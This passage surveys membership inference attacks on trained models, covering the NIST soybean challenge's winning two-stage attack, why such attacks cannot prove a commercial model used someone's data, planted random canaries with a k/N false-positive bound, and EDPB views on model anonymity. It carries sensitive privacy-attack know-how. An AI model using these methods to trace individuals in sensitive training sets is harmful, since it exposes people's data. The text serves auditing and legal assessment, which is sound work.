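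The server in this audit follows the protocol, which lets it choose the bank. Comparing banks wouldn't expose the server, since every client gets the same one. Aketi and colleagues simulated a million trials with each canary and a million without, which they consider too many to run routinely in a working system. They plan to look for a version of the audit that needs only one run.

### The NIST challenge

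In audits, developers attack their own systems, but in the NIST soybean exercise, outside teams attacked models that the organisers had trained. De Carvalho Bertoli, whose entry was the most successful, analysed the results in April 2026.

Four clients had trained models to predict the colour of soybean seeds from the plants' genes. The server was the attacker and could query each client's model separately. For each of 73 plants in the blind test, it had to identify which client had trained on the plant, or determine that none had. This task combines membership inference with source inference. One of the four clients was helping the attacker and had revealed which of the plants were its own.

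The winning attack had two stages:

1. For each client, train seven standard classifiers to tell possible members from plants that no client had used. The labels were poor: at the colluding client, 10 of the 23 possible members were not in fact members.
2. Train another classifier to combine the seven scores with the model's loss. This one learned from the colluding client's plants, whose membership was certain.

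The attacker then named the client with the highest score if that score clearly stood out, and otherwise answered that no client had used the planted data. De Carvalho Bertoli estimates that guessing would be right about 26% of the time.

| Protection | Winning attack | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% (39 of 73) | 30% |
| ε = 200 | 38% (28 of 73) | 29% |
| ε = 10 | 25% (18 of 73) | 27% |

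An ε of 200 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, but the attack was still much less accurate against the protected models. Some of that drop may be due to those models' different design and training method. With 73 plants, the lead over the next entry at ε = 200 could be luck. Luck probably doesn't explain the leak itself, since guessing would produce 28 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time.

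In a separate test on the colluding client's model, which attack worked better depended on whether the model was protected. The test included 13 members and 103 non-members, and the threshold allowed at most one false positive. Without protection, a simple attack based on the loss identified 12 members and the combined attack identified 6. With protection at ε = 200, the combined attack still identified 4 members but the simple attack identified none, so an auditor who tried only the simple attack would have missed the leak.

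The test flagged four of 13 members and one of 103 non-members, which is close to the 30% and 1% in the worked example. These rates imply an ε of at least 3.5, but allowing for sampling error lowers that bound to about 0.5. The test is good evidence that information leaks, but it can't show how much.

At ε = 10, neither attack identified anyone, but the models were also of little use. In de Carvalho Bertoli's own simulation of the federation, they reached about 93% accuracy without noise, 80% to 85% at ε = 200, and between 16% and 47% at ε = 10, where guessing among the four colours would give 25%.

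Each record describes one plant, so testing the record is the same as tracing the plant. The same would be true in a study where each patient contributes one genome, but not where patients have many scans at several hospitals.

### Proving that a model used someone's data

The attacker can also be someone checking whether a model was trained on their own data, as Song and Shmatikov intended for their attack on text models. They note that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to know how their data are processed, and cite DeepMind's unauthorised use of British patients' records as a case where such checks would matter. Authors, photographers and newspapers have a similar interest, and several have sued AI companies over the use of their work.

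*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) distinguishes these claims from internal audits. In an audit, the model's owner runs the attack and knows the right answers. In a dispute, the owner may contest the result, and a judge has to decide how likely the accusation is to be false.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that attacks on ordinary data can't answer that question for large commercial models. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the attack would indicate that the claimant's data were used if this model's developer had left them out but otherwise trained the model the same way. Measuring this rate would require training many models without those data, but the claimant doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact training method, and training even one such model would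 cost far too much.

Researchers have therefore used substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each:

- **Newer data.** A newspaper can test the attack on articles published after the model was trained. But newer articles mention new people and events, so the model may predict them worse for reasons that have nothing to do with membership.
- **Newer data, selected to match.** Choosing articles that resemble the older ones reduces this problem, but the resulting test detects little and applies to few cases.
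- **Unpublished drafts.** A draft closely resembles the article that replaced it. But other websites may have quoted the published version, and a model trained on those websites would predict it better than the draft even if it never saw the article itself.

Testing other people's data can also give the wrong false positive rate for a particular person, even if the data are perfectly matched. Suppose half of all models trained without Maria's letters would happen to predict them very well, but no model would do this for anyone else's letters. Tests on other people would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the rate for Maria would be 50%. This is an extreme case of the problem Jälkö and colleagues found with pooled error rates.

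The objection is weaker for a small federated model. A group of hospitals could retrain it many times without Maria's records and measure the false positive rate directly. But only the hospitals could do that, and they could look up whether they had used her records. A test would be useful mainly to people who didn't trust the hospitals' answer, and they would have little reason to trust the retraining either.

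### Planting random data

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from data that the claimant planted in advance. For example, a newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publishing it. If it later suspects that a company trained a model on the article, it ranks all possible nine-digit numbers by the model's loss on them, from lowest to highest. It accuses the company only if the number it added is among the k lowest.

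If the model learned nothing from the article or a copy of it, the real number is no more likely than any other to be near the top. Only k of the N possible numbers can be among the k lowest, so

FPR ≤ k/N

With a billion possible numbers and k = 1,000, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. This bound holds regardless of the model's design or other training data. The unused numbers provide the comparison group that ordinary data lack. The cosine test by Andrew and colleagues works similarly because random directions that nobody used have a known distribution of scores.

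The guarantee holds only if the newspaper chose the number at random and did not change it later, and the newspaper would need to be able to prove both. The guarantee also limits only false accusations. A model might train on the article once and retain no trace of the number, in which case the newspaper would learn nothing. If another website had copied the article with its number, a positive result would show that the model had learned from the text but not where the company got it.

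People in a federation have fewer opportunities to do this. Someone could type a random phrase into a phone keyboard every day and later look for it in the model, but client-level differential privacy is designed to hide that kind of trace. A patient can't add a random number to a brain scan. A hospital could plant an artificial patient in its own data, but that would show only that training had used the hospital's data, and Maria's records might still have been left out.

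Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can alter data with a hidden, randomly chosen watermark before publishing them, and later test whether a model responds to it. The owner can also get the model to reproduce a long passage, which would be extremely unlikely if the model had never trained on the text. Both methods suit publishers of text and images better than they suit patients.

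### Attacks and anonymity in European law

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou's summary for *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). Authorities have to judge each model separately.

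In slides for a webinar held by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the secretariat of the EDPB (2025) explains that a model can be anonymous if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the personal data used to create it, either directly from the model or by querying it. To assess a developer's claim, authorities can examine how the developer chose and prepared the data, any internal or external audits, and how well the model resists attacks. The slides list membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction of the training data among these attacks. The law firm William Fry also includes membership inference among the methods to consider when judging whether the risk of extraction is insignificant.

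This makes attack results legally relevant even when they would not convince a judge that a particular person's data were used. The developer has to demonstrate anonymity with evidence, according to IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*. A successful tracing attack would count against the claim of anonymity, particularly if membership is sensitive, as in a model trained only on data from people with HIV. A failed attack would support the claim only to the extent that the attack was strong. An authority should also check whether the attack tried to trace people or only single records.

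The opinion builds on 2014 guidance for checking whether anyone can single out a person in the data, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. According to the IAPP article, the EDPB's work programme for 2024 and 2025 pointed to an update of that guidance.
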